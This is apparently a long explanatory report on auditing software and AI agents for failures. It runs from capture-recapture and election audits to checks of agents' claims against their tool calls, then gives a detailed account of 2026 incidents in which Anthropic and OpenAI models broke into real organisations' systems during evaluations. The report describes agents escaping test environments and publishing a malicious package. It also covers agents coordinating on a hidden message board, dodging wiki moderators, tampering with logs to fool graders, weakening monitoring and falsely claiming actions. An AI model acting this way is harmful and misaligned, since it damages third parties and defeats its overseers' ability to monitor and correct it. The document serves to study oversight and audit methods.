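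The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on payments and the other on permissions, they will have few findings in common even if together they have found nearly every failure. The overlap also shrinks if they describe one failure in different words and the auditor counts it as two. In the first example, an auditor who recognised only six of the nine shared findings would estimate 150 failures instead of 100. If the reviewers discuss their findings with each other, they will have more in common, which lowers the estimate.

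### How accurate the estimates have been

Software inspection, in which several people read a document or program to find its faults, offers the best test of capture–recapture. Inspections usually miss many faults. A literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found that they detect 57% of faults on average.

Briand and colleagues used records of NASA software professionals reading documents with 15 to 29 known faults. Six to eight people had read each document, so the researchers could form many imaginary teams of different sizes and compare each team's estimate with the true number of faults. The estimates were mostly too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six formulas they tested was satisfactory, and one three-person team's estimate was 15 times the true number.

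Larger teams did better with formulas that allow some faults to be harder to find than others. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, these formulas had a median error of between 5% and 16% with four or more inspectors. The researchers recommended one called the jackknife, which relies on how many faults only one inspector found. Its simplest version for k reviewers is:

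estimated failures = different failures found + (k − 1)/k × failures found by only one reviewer

The jackknife doesn't correct for blind spots that all the reviewers share. Four reviewers in company B would find about 49 different failures, eight of them found by only one reviewer each. The estimate would be 49 + ¾ × 8, or 55, when there are 100. A formula can allow for failures that reviewers rarely find, but not for failures that nobody ever finds, because those don't affect the counts.

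Many companies could not afford four reviewers for every record. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections, varying the inspectors' ability and the difficulty of the faults. They found that the two-person formula, corrected for small numbers, led to better decisions about reinspecting documents than the common practice of never reinspecting. An estimate can therefore help an auditor decide whether to keep looking even if it is too inaccurate to publish as a failure count. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) concluded that most studies had evaluated the formulas and that experience of applying them was still needed.

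### What to report beside "no further failures found"

A statement such as Anthropic's in 2026, that a wider scan found no similar cases, is hard to interpret without four other pieces of information. An auditor who found no failures in a sample of an agent's runs might report them like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | June's log, which holds 9,400 of the 10,000 runs on the model supplier's invoice |
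| Sample | 300 runs drawn at random, all read in full |
| Measured sensitivity | 90%: reviewers found 36 of 40 planted failures scattered among ordinary runs |
| Failure types tested | Deleted files only |

This means the agent may have wrongly deleted files in up to 1.1% of the logged runs, or about 104 runs. The measured sensitivity is uncertain and could be as low as 76%, which would raise the upper limit to about 123 runs. The 600 runs missing from the log could contain any number of further deletions. The audit gives no upper limit for payments in the wrong currency, even within the log, because nobody tested whether the reviewers could recognise one.

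The calculation wouldn't apply if the auditor had picked the 300 runs because they looked suspicious. The report should also explain how the auditor tested the reviewers, since reviewers may find more planted failures in a special test than in their daily work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends measuring a reviewer's error rates on records drawn by the same sampling method as the audit, because a set chosen for convenience may be easier or harder to judge.

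## Which audits work without knowing the kind of failure in advance?

An auditor can sometimes detect a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, and that therefore couldn't be planted, by comparing the system's result with one from another source. If the shop's agent reports £1,940 of refunds and the bank statement shows that £3,880 left the account, something has gone wrong, whether the cause was a second run, a wrong currency or theft. This requires an outside reference, such as the bank statement, or at least a written rule the agent should have followed. Without either, the audit depends on a person noticing something unfamiliar in the logs and recognising that it matters.

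### Checking a machine's count against paper

Election officials have developed the fullest version of this kind of audit. Where voters mark paper ballots and machines count them, the paper is an independent record for checking the count. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would produce the same winner. If they don't get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result. Colorado ran the first coordinated statewide set of these audits in November 2017, according to Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018), in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*.

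The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count. The share of audited results that are wrong can be lower than 5%, because most reported winners may have won, and an accurate hand count would confirm them.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains how auditors know when to stop. Suppose a machine counts 10,000 ballots and reports 5,500 votes for Ann and 4,500 for Bob. Ann leads by 1,000 votes. Her lead divided by the number of ballots cast, called the diluted margin, is 10%. The machine also exports its reading of each ballot. The auditors check that these readings add up to the announced totals, then draw ballots at random and compare each with the machine's reading of it.

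If Ann didn't win, the machine must have overstated her lead by at least 1,000 votes. Each misread ballot can add at most two votes to that error, which happens when the machine gives Ann a vote meant for Bob. So at least 500 ballots, or 5%, must have been misread. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots include none of them is at most 0.95^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59.

Lindeman and Stark's rule requires slightly more ballots, because it also lets auditors continue after finding errors. If they find none, the number they need is:

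ballots = −2.08 × ln(risk limit) / diluted margin

Lindeman and Stark apply the rule at a risk limit of 10% and get 4.8/0.10, or 48 ballots. At a risk limit of 5%, it gives 6.23/0.10, which rounds up to 63 ballots.

Errors that favoured Ann increase the sample. At this margin, a machine error that overstated her lead by one vote, such as missing a faint mark for Bob, adds about 14 ballots. Counting a vote for Bob as a vote for Ann adds about 70, because a properly working machine should almost never do this. The calculation is the same whether the cause was a programming error, a dirty scanner or fraud.

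For machines that report only totals, auditors can use ballot polling, in which they draw ballots and check whether the reported winner leads by enough in the sample. The table assumes two candidates, no blank ballots and an accurate machine count. The polling figures are averages because the number depends on which ballots the auditors draw.

| Winner's lead | Comparison, 10% risk limit | Comparison, 5% risk limit | Polling, 10% risk limit |
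|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 32 | 120 |
| 10% | 48 | 63 | 480 |
| 4% | 120 | 156 | 3,860 |

Auditors also need to examine far fewer ballots when they compare them individually instead of in batches. For a presidential election in California with a risk limit of 5%, Stark (2023) estimates that they would need about 70 ballots if they compared them individually and about 26,700 if they compared batches. A company that stores each decision its system makes, and can match it to independent evidence, has a similar advantage over one that keeps only daily totals.

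Auditors must draw ballots at random, and nobody should be able to predict the draw, because a cheat who knew which ballots the auditors would check could alter the others. Texas chose ballots for its first statewide risk-limiting audit, in November 2026, by rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026).

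### What the paper can't settle

A risk-limiting audit can correct a wrong result without identifying the cause. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) notes that auditors can always identify misread ballots in the sample when they compare individual ballots, but never when they use polling. Even when auditors find a misread ballot, they can't tell from it whether the scanner, its settings or its software was at fault.

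A mismatch between an audit and a system's record doesn't show which one is wrong. *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (Wyoming Public Media, 2026) reports that a 2026 hand count in Campbell County, Wyoming, produced ten discrepancies with the machines, and that the auditors attributed all ten to their own mistakes. In a trial audit in Rhode Island, described by the Brennan Center, one of 550 checked votes differed from the machine's record. Because the auditors still had the ballot, they could see that it clearly supported the machine and that they had probably read the neighbouring question.

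The problem is more serious when the paper ballots are wrong. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". Officials therefore need a compliance audit first, to check how the ballots were stored and whether all of them are there. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) likewise says that a risk-limiting audit generally can't detect an unreliable paper trail.

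This could happen in Georgia, where touch-screen machines print a ballot with the voter's choices in text and in a code that a scanner reads, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). If a machine printed the wrong name and the voter didn't notice, a hand count would confirm the wrong vote. After a runoff in June 2026, officials hand-counted 401 batches and found over 99.99% agreement with the machines, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). That is good evidence that the machines counted the paper correctly, but not that voters had checked what the machines printed.

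Election audits can use small samples because a few misread ballots rarely change the winner, but a single failure by an AI agent may be a disaster. If one of 10,000 runs deleted a customer's database, a random sample of 63 runs would have a 0.63% chance of including it. The method therefore works for claims about totals, such as that one agent completed more tasks than another, but not for claims that an agent never did something.

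### Reconciliation and recomputation

Reconciliation compares totals that should agree. It can cover every record, so it can reveal a single missing item that a sample would probably not catch. In Boulder County, Colorado, officials check that there are no more votes than ballots and no more ballots than eligible voters, according to Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). North Carolina compares the number of voters who checked in with the number of ballots. In its 2026 primary, the two numbers matched exactly in 44 of 100 counties and differed by no more than ten in any county, according to Carolina Journal's *State board certifies 2026 primary, audits confirm accuracy* (2026).

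Totals can agree even when the records behind them are wrong. A machine that swapped Ann's and Bob's votes would pass both checks, and the shop's agent could pay the right total to the wrong customers. To catch the agent's error, the auditor would have to match each payment to a customer who was owed one, using a list that didn't come from the agent.

In recomputation, an auditor works out the result again from the original inputs. For a loan decision, the auditor could take the applicant's income from the bank's records, apply the lending policy and compare the answer with the program's. This reveals a wrong decision even if the auditor doesn't know how the program fails. But if the auditor copies a wrong income from the program's output, or applies the same mistaken rule as the program, such as Michigan's averaging of wages, the two answers will agree and both be wrong.

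### Comparing what an agent says with what it does

An auditor can check an agent's statements about its own actions against its recorded tool calls. If the agent tells a customer "I've logged your complaint" and the log contains no such call, the statement is false. The auditor doesn't need to know why the agent said it.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, ran this check on agents in simulated conversations about programming, finance and medicine. In one evaluation of a programming agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, the check flagged 8 of 50 turns because the agent claimed actions it hadn't taken. In another, a financial agent was supposed to call a logging tool after any substantive discussion of finance. This came up in 40 turns, but the agent made the call only 10 times.

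Bousetouane calls these detections objective because they don't depend on an AI model's opinion once the log is available. That is true of checking whether a call appears in the log, but somebody still has to decide which sentences count as claims. One of the flagged phrases, "I'll verify", was a promise that the agent might have kept later. Somebody also has to decide which discussions were substantive and whether one call could cover several of them.

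The study covered 23,500 turns, but these two cases are illustrations and don't give a general rate of false claims. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

Even if every claim matches a recorded call, the auditor still needs an independent reference to establish that the call had its intended effect.

### Turning instructions into tests

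An agent's instructions often contain dozens of rules, and an auditor can check logs against all of them without first guessing which ones the agent is likely to break. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool for doing this. A language model reads the agent's instructions and extracts explicit rules, such as "verify the customer's identity before changing the account". It also predicts which tool calls the task will require. Other model calls then compare the transcript with the rules and the prediction, and score it from 0 to 100.

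AgentPex checked 424 transcripts from a newer version of the TAU-bench customer service benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in 58 of its runs, but AgentPex found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of those (83%). The benchmark couldn't have detected most of these violations, because it mainly checks the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer.

Many of the violations behind the 83% figure were probably minor. By far the most common was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the instructions prohibited. This accounted for 449 of the 723 violations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and occurred in 128 of its 140 transcripts. The results for o4-mini, a model from OpenAI, were more worrying. It had about the same success rate as the other two models tested, but AgentPex found seven cases in which it skipped a required identity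 check. Neither of the other models did this.

Some flags also have a weaker basis than a written rule. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking the bookings up again afterwards, a step in the plan the tool had predicted using a language model. The extra check may be good practice, but skipping it isn't necessarily a failure.

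AgentPex was much less useful for finding runs that had failed at the task itself. Sharma and colleagues tested whether low scores for following the output rules could identify these runs, and a cut-off of 65 flagged 48% of them. In a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run would have the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that a conversation doesn't always reveal errors in the database. An auditor would therefore also need to check outcomes.

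Human reviewers examined 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged and found no false alarms, but with so few cases, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 21%. They examined only two results that the tool had passed, too few to estimate how many violations it misses. The reviewers could also see the tool's verdicts, which may have influenced them. Sharma and colleagues were testing their own tool, and they used only one benchmark.

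The approach costs only about two cents per transcript, and it can find violations that nobody had thought to look for. But it can't find a failure that the instructions don't cover. If the shop's instructions never mention currency, an agent could refund customers in dollars instead of pounds without breaking any of the extracted rules.

### Searching without a reference or a rule

Auditors can try to find failures they didn't anticipate by reading logs without a list of categories. When researchers read benchmark logs this way, three of the threats they found didn't fit their existing theory. But nobody knows how many other kinds of threats they missed, and few companies can afford to have people read more than a small share of their logs.

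Clustering lets people survey far more logs. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and names each group for analysts to look through. Anthropic's tests on artificial conversations with known topics show that Clio can sort by topic, but not that it can find failures. Clio also exposed a network of spam accounts whose individual conversations could look harmless, which is better evidence for auditors. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, can also group the behaviour it finds in transcripts, but the leaderboard audit didn't test this use because its categories were fixed in advance.

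Suppose a clustering tool sorts the shop's 10,000 runs and labels one group of 40 "refunds to overseas customers". That group may contain all the wrong-currency payments, but the name sounds harmless. Somebody has to open it, notice the dollar signs and realise that the shop owed those customers pounds. A failure that happened only once may not form its own group, and would probably end up among hundreds of ordinary refunds.

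Another approach is to pay people to find mistakes. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers to find web pages that a program would misclassify, for example by failing to recognise hate speech. Workers earned more when the program was confident in its wrong answer, which encouraged them to look for errors that its developers didn't suspect. They found such errors more often than reviewers who checked a sample of the program's decisions. This worked partly because most people can judge a web page. The method would be harder to use on an agent that manages a database, since few people could tell which of its actions were wrong.

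People affected by a system may notice a failure without knowing how the system works. In 2026, for example, outsiders detected activity that OpenAI only later traced to its own agents. But reports are an unreliable way to count failures. Hospital staff reported almost none of the harm that reviewers found in patients' records. People are also more likely to report failures that give them a reason to complain. A customer who never received a refund will probably contact the shop, but one who was refunded twice may not.

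## What did AI developers find, and miss, when they searched their own logs in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each searched their own models' logs for past break-ins. Both companies had been testing how well their models could attack computer systems, and some of the models had reached real systems. Each company searched more than once and later found some of what it had missed earlier.

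### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic started checking whether its own models had done anything similar (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It searched 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. On the first day, it found runs in which a model may have reached it, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the end of the second day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

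In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system after it could no longer reach its intended target.

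The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. Anthropic found it within two days of learning what to look for. In the code-review experiment described earlier, a warning similarly helped many developers find a security hole they had missed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had found the incidents earlier. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but afterwards it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts. The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Even if the sample included one, the reviewer would still have needed to recognise that the system under attack was real.

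### The transcripts that the search left out

Anthropic had used an AI agent for the July search to save time. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. The model had tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

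This incident came to light partly by luck, since Anthropic noticed the gap only because an outside reviewer needed the files. An auditor could have looked for the gap in July by comparing a list of every test the company had run with a list of the transcripts it had searched.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

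This is much stronger evidence than the July search, because far fewer transcripts were left out. But Anthropic doesn't report using planted failures to measure the search's sensitivity. The four known incidents are a weak substitute, because finding all four gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 40% to 100%. Even that range assumes that any undiscovered incidents resemble the ones Anthropic already knew about when it designed the search. The second stage also depended on Claude's judgement, and in a separate test one of Anthropic's Claude-based monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

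The result also covers only serious failures that involved the internet. If a model had deleted files on an isolated machine, its transcript might never have reached the second stage. In August, Anthropic's monitors had found several setup faults that models had exploited in its own test environments, though none led to a break-in outside them.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault was in how people had set up the tests. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

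Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and partly to recklessness.

The July reviewers' report described the most important passage, in which Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The reviewers largely accepted this as a sincere mistake. For the September review, Anthropic tested whether the model's explanation fitted its behaviour.

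To test how Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence during the incident, the researchers showed the tool results it had received, one at a time, to other copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias against treating evidence as real, because the copies saw each result without the earlier context, including the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement would have given a model that trusted the prompt some reason to doubt what it saw.

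The researchers also cut the transcript off at chosen points, added a question from a human and collected the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when told its answer would be private.

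The strongest evidence against the July explanation came from resampling, in which researchers edit a transcript and let the model continue it. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it treated the internet as a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop more often. The researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of all continuations, about as often as before.

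Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when the researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet, but in 22% of continuations it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the model's view of its surroundings affected its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Resampling gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had recognised during the incident that its target was a real company. The model acted against the company in 67% of continuations when given more evidence that it was real, compared with 69% without that evidence. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero. Stating which targets are allowed would therefore do more to prevent this failure than making real systems easier to recognise.

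The third incident had looked the most encouraging in July because the research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within another 120 actions. If the chances weren't independent, it might have carried on much longer. A reviewer who read only the original transcript would have seen the model stop but couldn't have known how unusual that was.

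Interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words, contributed less. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, one such tool's description of the model's internal activity suggested that the environment was real. But the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

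The revised explanation isn't settled either. Language models graded most of the outputs in these experiments, and people couldn't check all the grades. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company also had to correct its September account, which first said that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. The model had broken into only one.

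An auditor with only the transcripts couldn't have repeated the resampling, because it requires access to the model. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review in which METR would have that access and all the transcripts. By September the two had signed an agreement that also lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, so METR may not finish before November.

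### What OpenAI noticed before the break-in

OpenAI had received several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, the earliest of them in May, according to its technical report. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied agents with software. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a weakness in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access.

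On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

A week later, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

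Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The June alert was probably less clear at the time than it looks now, because hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability. The responders had to judge whether the agents had gone beyond the test, and a scan of the network alone wouldn't have been enough to show that.

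### How OpenAI learned about Hugging Face

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.

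On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's systems. The activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

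Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but hadn't identified the attackers. OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts but hadn't noticed that the transcripts described an attack on Hugging Face. The companies made the connection by comparing two sets of records from different systems.

Once it knew what had happened, OpenAI used newer methods to search the chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended tools during one of the training runs for the main model involved. The rate of more serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had also risen sharply during that run. Monitoring only the overall rate of unauthorised communication would have missed this rise, because the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

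The search also showed that a reviewer could have used scores alone to choose runs for closer reading, without knowing that the message board existed. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

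OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. Their 91-page report concentrates on how the agents worked together through the message board. METR (2026) quotes the chains of thought of different agents to illustrate how a typical agent found the board and joined the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, the agents were looking online for solutions to cheat with, and the longer an agent was allowed to work on a task, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

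OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, from 7 to 13 July, but METR's report includes the earlier activity. METR says its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's investigation process. The investigators could therefore study why agents had joined the attack, but their task didn't include finding out why nobody at OpenAI had followed up the warnings in May.

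METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigation's limited scope matters more than the free use, because it determined which logs and decisions the investigators examined.

### Traces on other people's websites

OpenAI's agents had also left messages on public websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes the best-known case. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Moderators had deleted many of the posts, but the researchers reconstructed them from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September.

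The moderators had noticed the posts long before that and were already deleting them in June. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, which cites Reuters for the date, an agent remarked on 19 June that the deletions seemed to be going in alphabetical order. One agent created a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

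Someone at OpenAI may have discovered the posts before the outside researchers did. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki (Fortune, 2026). They inferred that employees had probably discovered the posts and shut the agents down. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't disclose the episode, so the outside researchers were the first to make it public.

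Others soon found more traces. A later article in Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits that agents made between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents had requested the same news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university's public web statistics recorded these requests, which contained searches of FBI crime data.

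In all these cases, the evidence was in records that belonged to someone else and that OpenAI's agents hadn't been able to erase. An AI company's audit wouldn't normally include a university's web statistics, for example. With these records, outsiders could find some of the agents' activity without access to any transcripts. But a chemistry teacher who sees strange edits has little chance of working out which company's agents made them, so this kind of evidence may go unexplained until someone connects several cases.

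### Fifty petabytes of logs

In late summer, OpenAI began a much wider review of its models' activity on the internet. According to MeriTalk, it said publicly on 25 September that it had notified dozens of organisations. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, quotes a 30 September update saying that the number had passed 100 by 26 September. The number may not have jumped overnight, since "dozens" could already have meant close to 100.

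The review covers about 50 petabytes of logs. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, a Reuters report, gives the same figures for the volume of logs and the number of organisations, and it attributes the number of organisations to an OpenAI blog post. Both articles' figures ultimately come from OpenAI, so the articles don't independently confirm each other.

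OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model got round the organisation's security controls or made its services less available, and says it sends a notice when in doubt. So the more than 100 notifications don't necessarily mean more than 100 break-ins. Some cases involved what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as the posts on the wiki. In others, models used passwords or access keys that someone had left exposed on the internet.

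OpenAI estimates that one person would need about 66 million years to read as much plain text as these logs contain. It runs the review on about 7,000 specialised processors, which cost more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, AI models go through the results in three passes, and human investigators examine the cases that remain.

The investigators can therefore find only failures that get through all four stages. If each stage kept 90% of the real failures that reached it, about 66% (0.9⁴) would reach an investigator. Hiring more investigators would not recover the other 34%. OpenAI could measure the actual loss by planting failures or checking a sample of the rejected records.

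One month into the review, OpenAI hadn't found another break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face. It is working backwards month by month and expects to find more cases. The result so far applies only to the months it has searched and to failures that its AI reviewers can recognise.

The review has found incidents that nobody had made public. In June, OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in unauthorised ways. One of the models' tasks was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August and notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. It says the models didn't access any individual medical or crime records.

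### How long discovery took

The table covers the incidents for which the companies or outside researchers have given dates.

| Activity | When it happened | When it came to light | Who discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | Anthropic, after collecting transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| Three break-ins by later Claude models | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months |
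| Message board on OpenAI's server | From 12 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team | About 2 weeks |
| Agents' administrator control of the server | From 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI, after the server went down | 9 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | At most 5 days |
| OpenAI's part in that break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | 7–9 days |
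| Posts on the German wiki | By June | June | The wiki's moderators | Not known |
| Edits to the chemistry wiki | May to July | By 9 September | Outside researchers | Up to about 4 months |
| Access to Australian government websites | June | Mid-August | OpenAI | About 2 months |

Delays were shortest when the activity disrupted something or when the victim was watching for attacks. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, unlike many of the organisations whose websites the agents used. Delays were longest when the activity caused no visible trouble for the company that ran the models.

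Typical delays are probably longer than those in the table, because the table leaves out incidents still undiscovered. As OpenAI works further back through its logs, any new cases it finds will be older.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, which it had found in its own tests of Mythos 5. The model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. As of September, Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts of those tests.

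### Why the reviews missed what they missed

None of these incidents is known to have been missed because the logs lacked a record of it. But these searches couldn't have found such a case, so this is only weak evidence that the logs were complete. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to fool the programs that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. But OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal monitoring, so a future review can't assume that the records are intact.

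Anthropic's longest delay occurred because the July search had left out the January transcripts. The delay with the other three Claude incidents was at least partly due to Anthropic having reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A more thorough search can find incidents missed this way, even without new knowledge of how the models behave.

Failures to recognize a problem were harder to correct. Anthropic's reviewers in July read the chain of thought in which Mythos 5 raised doubts and then dismissed them, but they attributed the incident mainly to the test set-up. Until then, the company hadn't closely tracked biased reasoning or measured it across training runs. More reviewers who took the model's explanation at face value would only have agreed with the July conclusion. Anthropic changed its conclusion after it found ways to test the explanation.

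Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false positives. Automated monitors had flagged tasks in Anthropic's training environments that a model could cheat on, and because of the dismissals, some of these tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the conditions for dismissing a flag. That should reduce such mistakes, though reviewers may spend more time on false alarms.

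OpenAI's warnings in May and June don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The logs recorded the message board, a team or an alert drew attention to it, and staff correctly described what the agents were doing but let the test continue. A review can therefore detect a failure without preventing the next one, because someone also has to decide that the finding requires action and tell a person who can take it.

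How OpenAI classified a problem seems to have affected how it responded. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it had historically treated misaligned behaviour by its models largely as a research question, to be reported in research publications. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, started working with the victim immediately and told the public the next day. It treated the wiki posts as a research question and acknowledged them publicly only after outsiders published their report.

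OpenAI said in September that it would publish rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Such rules would help with cases like the June alert if they also specified when on-call staff must stop a test and whom they must inform. In June, the responders had to decide this themselves, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

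## Can AI reviewers make up for what people miss?

Companies use AI reviewers mainly because their agents produce far more text than people can read. The 21,730 agent runs behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs (a token is a word or part of one). A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 60 working years to read them all, although some of the text repeats.

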